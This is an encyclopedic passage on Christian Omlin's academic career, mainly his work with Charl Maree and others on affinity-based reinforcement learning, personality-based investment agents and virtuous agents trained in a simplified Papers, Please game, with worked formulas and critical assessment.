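Staudemeyer was Omlin's doctoral student at Western Cape. The university's repository lists Omlin as adviser of Staudemeyer's thesis, *The importance of time*, and dates it 2024, but the research is clearly older, because the same claims appear in nearly the same words in the 2015 article. Omlin left his full professorship there in 2004 but continued to supervise Western Cape students from abroad. Sheikh's master's thesis, *Robust Recognition of Facial Expressions on Noise Degraded Facial Images* (2011), examined how well the Gabor method coped with noisy images. It lists Omlin as co-supervisor with Connan, while Omlin held the post in Cyprus.

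Whitehill wrote in his acknowledgements that Omlin, his supervisor, often reminded students that the thesis was their own and its problems theirs to solve. Whitehill found this demanding at a university with few material resources and a small research staff, but said it taught him to turn confusion into well-posed questions. He also thanked Omlin for encouragement when the work was frustrating.

Omlin's most frequent co-author in these years was Rohitash Chandra, with whom he published a dozen papers between 2005 and 2016. Omlin seems to have supervised him at first, although the CV does not mark which co-authors were students. Much of their work combined recurrent networks with hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence by the probabilities of moving between unseen states. They trained these hybrids with evolutionary algorithms, which keep and vary the best of many candidate solutions,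 and applied the hybrids to speech sounds. They also extracted deterministic and fuzzy automata from recurrent networks, continuing Omlin's research of the 1990s during his time in Fiji. Other joint papers covered the conservation of renosterveld, a South African shrubland, and the prediction of cyclone tracks.

Omlin kept up several other collaborations as he changed posts. He and Hima Vadapalli published on facial action units from 2009 to 2014. They used recurrent networks to follow a movement through a sequence of images, whereas Whitehill had classified single images. With Bénard Wiese, Omlin applied LSTM networks to credit card fraud in a 2009 book chapter. Edward Zimudzi, Omlin and two colleagues published their work on drone images of mangrove forests in 2018 and 2019, as Omlin was settling in Norway.

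## The University of Agder since 2018

Omlin joined the University of Agder in September 2018 as a professor in the Department of Information and Communication Technology in Grimstad. His staff page lists courses on the principles of artificial intelligence, algorithms and urban computing, and one called Artificial Intelligence in Society. He also supervises master's theses and gives guest lectures on digital health. The Norwegian version of the page, dated 16 April 2024, gives his title as professor and lists publications up to that year.

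On his staff page, Omlin also says that the ambition for autonomy needs to be balanced against the need for trust in autonomous systems. He regards explainable AI, security, privacy, ethics and morality as parts of AI governance. In 2023 he and Waddah Saeed published a "meta-survey" of explainable AI, a survey of earlier surveys, on the field's current challenges and future opportunities.

Much of his research at UiA is applied. He and his co-authors have written about ageing wind farms, sleep stages, traffic video and faults in industrial control loops. Omlin, Mulugeta Asres and colleagues also developed deep learning models for the CMS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The models detect faults in data from the detector's hadron calorimeter. Unlike most earlier attempts to automate this monitoring, they account for how readings change over time.

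### The link with CAIR

Omlin's papers with Charl Maree and Ajay Vishwanath list his affiliation as UiA's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research (CAIR), but CAIR has no entry for him on its staff page. It names him only as a partner in a project on ChatGPT in history teaching, together with Apostolos Spanos and Turgay Celik, with whom he had published in 2014.

Omlin's co-authors also link him to CAIR. Maree, Vishwanath and Asres all have entries on its page, as do his five co-authors on the 2019 manuscript *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*. One of the five is Ole-Christoffer Granmo, CAIR's founding director, who created the Tsetlin machine in 2018. This learning method builds logical rules, which people can read more easily than the weights of a neural network.

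### Affinity-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to increase the total reward. If the policy is a deep neural network, even its developers may not know what strategy the agent has learned.

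Omlin and Maree tried to make a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour understandable by choosing part of it before training. Most explanation methods examine the agent after training, as Omlin's rule extraction did with recurrent networks in the 1990s. Maree worked at the Norwegian bank Sparebank 1 SR-Bank during this research and received his Ph.D. from UiA in 2023. The university's publication list names Omlin as the second contributor to Maree's thesis, *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which suggests that he supervised it.

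Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, changed the quantity that training maximizes to

J(θ) = E[R(s, a)] − λL

where L = (1/M) Σ_j (E[a_j] − π₀(a_j))².

θ is the network's weights, and E[R(s, a)] is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. M is the number of possible actions, and E[a_j] is the share of action j in the agent's behaviour. The developer chooses π₀(a_j), the share that action j should have. L is the average squared difference between the actual and chosen shares, and λ sets how much L counts against the reward.

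Suppose an agent can turn left, go straight or turn right, and the developer chooses shares of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. A policy that uses the three actions with shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 differs from these by 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The squares add up to 0.14, so L is about 0.047. With λ = 2, the penalty is about 0.093. If this policy has an expected reward of 1.00, its score is 0.907. A policy that matches the chosen shares scores higher, even with an expected reward of only 0.95. With λ = 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.023 and the first policy scores higher.

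Maree and Omlin used these shares and λ = 2 to train an agent to reach a destination on a six-by-six grid. The agent never turned left, and made a series of right turns when its destination lay to the left. They then trained two agents together, one to avoid left turns and the other to avoid right turns, and each took the shortest route that its restriction allowed. Drivers in right-hand traffic may similarly consider right turns safer than left turns.

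Adding a penalty of this kind is known as policy regularization. Earlier researchers had used it mainly to make training faster or more reliable, often with a target that varied from state to state. Maree and Omlin used one set of shares for all states so that people without expert knowledge could understand it.

This simplicity limits what the penalty in their algorithm can control. The penalty compares the chosen shares with the agent's actions averaged over a batch of training steps, so it influences how often the agent takes each action overall but doesn't determine when. This limitation hardly matters on the grid, but it became important when they applied the method to investment.

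### Investing by personality

In *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?* (2022), Maree and Omlin trained five agents to invest 10,000 Norwegian kroner (NOK) a month. Each agent represented one of the five personality traits in a standard psychological model and could divide the money among savings, property, stocks, luxury items and extra mortgage payments. The simulated customer began with a property worth 2 million NOK and a mortgage of the same amount. The simulation used historical indices for American stocks, Norwegian property and Norwegian interest rates, and luxury items lost 20% of their value each year.

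Experts scored how well each type of asset suited each trait, and Maree and Omlin turned the scores into shares. All five agents had the same reward, the growth in the value of the portfolio. The table gives the chosen shares and the value of each portfolio after 334 months, in millions of NOK:

| Trait | Savings | Property | Stocks | Luxury | Mortgage | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
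| Openness | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 18.8 |
| Extraversion | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.44 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.20 | 20.5 |
| Neuroticism | 0.64 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.24 | 16.4 |

(The paper prints 0.02 for the mortgage share under agreeableness. This is evidently a misprint, since the shares should add up to 1 and the experts' scores give 0.20.)

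The agents learned clearly different strategies. Buying only stocks would have been the most profitable policy in this period, and the extraversion agent did so because its chosen allocation happened to match that policy. The neuroticism agent ended with 11.3 million NOK less, or about 41% less. Maree and Omlin argued that the most profitable policy is not the best advice for everyone, because some customers would rather avoid large swings in value.

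Their argument relies on research by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who found that people are happier when their spending suits their personality. Maree and Omlin assumed that the same holds for investments. This is plausible, but neither this experiment nor the next measured happiness.

Real customers have a mixture of traits, so Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management*, trained another agent for each of four bank customers to divide the monthly sum among the five existing agents. They estimated each customer's personality by applying a recurrent network to six years of spending, sorted into 97 categories. As in the work of the 1990s, they examined the network's internal states and found clusters, this time of customers with the same dominant trait.

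The new agents maximized a "satisfaction index", which multiplies the value of each type of asset by the customer's calculated preference for it and adds up the results. For comparison, Maree and Omlin also mixed the five strategies in fixed proportions according to the customer's traits:

| Customer | Final value, trained mix (million NOK) | Final value, fixed mix (million NOK) | Satisfaction, trained mix | Satisfaction, fixed mix |
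|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.9 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| B | 22.0 | 21.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| C | 22.7 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 17.8 |
| D | 23.8 | 22.6 | 19.5 | 14.5 |

Training made a large difference only for customer D. Even there, the higher index is weak evidence that the customer was more satisfied, because the agent was trained to maximize that index, which comes from the experts' scores. The financial results are easier to judge. The customers had paid in 3.6 million NOK over 30 years, and all four portfolios reached between 75% and 86% of the 27.7 million that stocks alone would have produced. But the figures cover a single historical period with unusually strong stock prices, so they do not predict future returns.

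### What the preferences did not explain

The chosen shares did not explain everything the agents did. The conscientiousness agent first put all its money into property and later switched to mortgage payments. The agreeableness and neuroticism agents moved into savings towards the end, as a financial adviser might recommend to someone near retirement. Yet neither the reward nor the penalty included risk. Maree and Omlin wrote that their agents had learned the concept of risk avoidance, but said they did not know where it came from.

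They themselves raised the possibility that the agents were only maximizing profit within the chosen shares. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose stocks grow by 8% a year and savings by 3%. Putting 100 NOK into savings instead of stocks costs about 764 NOK over 30 years, but only 5 NOK over one year. An agent that has to put 44% of its money into savings at some point therefore loses least by waiting until the end, a strategy that looks cautious but requires no concept of risk.

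Maree and Omlin (2022) returned to the question in *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models*. They distinguished an interpretation, a person's reasoning about how a model behaves, from an explanation, a symbolic representation of how it works. They wrote that the chosen shares gave them an interpretation, but that they had not completely understood the agents because they lacked an explanation.

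To obtain one, they built a Markov model of each agent, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and of taking each action in a given state. They divided one market indicator into three ranges, another into two, and the age of the portfolio into 28 one-year steps. This gave 168 possible states, of which 102 occurred. Given only the starting state, the models reproduced the agents' investments closely, with some uncertainty when an agent changed its strategy.

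When Maree and Omlin varied the divisions, the age of the portfolio mattered more than the market indicators, so the agents had mostly learned to follow a schedule. This fits the explanation by compound growth but does not prove it. The method resembles Omlin's early research, since it also derives a finite-state machine from a trained network. Although Maree and Omlin had introduced affinity-based learning as an alternative to explaining agents after training, they eventually needed both.

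### Artificial virtuous agents

A developer who can give an agent a preference for property or right turns might use the same method to give it a preference for honesty. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn, Omlin and colleagues (2022) proposed this as a new approach to machine ethics, the attempt to build moral decision-making into AI systems.

Most earlier systems in this field followed one of two ethical theories. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it obeys a rule, and utilitarian ethics by whether it produces the best consequences for the most people. Vishwanath and colleagues objected that nobody can write rules for every situation, and that maximizing total benefit can sacrifice a minority. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, focuses on character. In this view, a person becomes honest or brave through practice and learns to find the "golden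 mean" between extremes, such as cowardice and recklessness. The researchers considered virtue ethics a good match for reinforcement learning, in which an agent also improves through experience.

For training, they chose role-playing games with moral dilemmas. They preferred *Papers, Please* to games such as *Batman: The Telltale Series*, in which the developers script each dilemma in advance. In *Papers, Please*, moral problems emerge gradually from routine work. The player is an immigration officer in a fictional country who checks travellers' documents and has to pay for the family's food and heating. A bribe would help the family, but the traveller who offers it may be a spy.

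Their simplified version has three places (office, restaurant and home) and eight actions, including accepting or rejecting a bribe and feeding or not feeding the family. The developer could favour honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%. Vishwanath and colleagues also suggested letting these shares depend on the situation, so that an officer with a sick relative would consider bravery half the time, and more often if the relative were dying.

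The 2022 paper presented a proposal but no trained agent. Vishwanath and Omlin ran an experiment in a similar game and published it in 2024 as *Exploring Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning for Designing Artificial Virtuous Agents in Stochastic Environments*. Ghasemi and Crowley describe the results in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The penalty moved the agent towards the virtuous action at different probabilities of arrest. As λ increased, the agent chose that action more often, until its frequency approached the share the developers had set.

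That outcome follows almost directly from the objective. Suppose an agent can only accept or reject a bribe, and the chosen share of rejections is 0.95. If accepting adds b to the expected reward, after allowing for the risk of arrest, and p is the probability of rejection, the score is

J = b(1 − p) − λ(p − 0.95)²

which is highest at p = 0.95 − b/(2λ), as long as this value is not negative. For b = 1, the agent rejects 45% of bribes with λ = 1, 70% with λ = 2 and 90% with λ = 10. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism works in a game with chance events, but says less about whether the agent has acquired a virtue.

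By the same formula, an agent with λ = 10 that is trained with bribes five times as large rejects only 70% of them. Ghasemi and Crowley regard persistence under changed incentives as the hallmark of virtue, and by that standard the agent's honesty depends too much on the size of the bribe. A larger λ reduces the problem, but the agent then gives less weight to the rest of its task.

### Who chooses the preferences

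The claim that an agent is interpretable because its preferences were set in advance is partly right. Anyone can see that the target for honesty is 0.95 and object to it, which nobody could do with thousands of network weights. But somebody has to choose the number. In the investment studies, experts decided which assets suited which personality, and a neural network estimated the personality from spending. A customer would have to trust both steps before the agent's preferences could count as their own.

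For ethical agents the choice is harder, since people disagree about what is right. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that they were trying to build a machine that behaves as well as people do in a particular context, not a morally perfect one. They took no position on whether moral truths are universal. They wrote that the makers may be mistaken, but that this is true of everything people make. This defence is reasonable for an agent in a game but less convincing for a system that makes decisions about large numbers of people, because the same mistake would affect all of them.

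A second problem is that the shares don't account for reasons. Vishwanath and colleagues followed Aristotle in requiring the right action for the right reasons, but a share describes only how often an action occurs. An officer who accepts one bribe in twenty at random meets a target of 95% honesty just as well as one who accepts a bribe only to buy medicine for a dying child. Shares that vary with the situation would distinguish the two, but the developer would have to specify them for many situations, and the longer list would be harder to interpret. Vishwanath and colleagues suggested supplementing the shares with other explanation methods, including causal models.

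They set aside the objection that a machine without consciousness or moral agency cannot be virtuous. By "artificial virtues" they meant traits defined for a particular application, such as a rescue robot's balance between risk-taking and caution. They also conceded that people might see a reward-driven agent as just another consequentialist, and answered that the penalty gives it a motive besides reward. Ghasemi and Crowley doubt that this answer is enough, and ask whether such methods can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single number, as J does by subtracting the penalty from the reward.

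The penalty changed behaviour as intended, but the main reason for doubt is that the test environments were small: a grid of 36 squares, a single investment history and a simplified game. Ghasemi and Crowley call the work on virtuous agents "a major step", but point out that the game had only one agent, the arrest probabilities were set externally, and the results were sensitive to the combination of λ and the chosen shares. They expect suitable values to be harder to find in more complex settings, and propose changing λ during training and applying the penalty only to selected actions.
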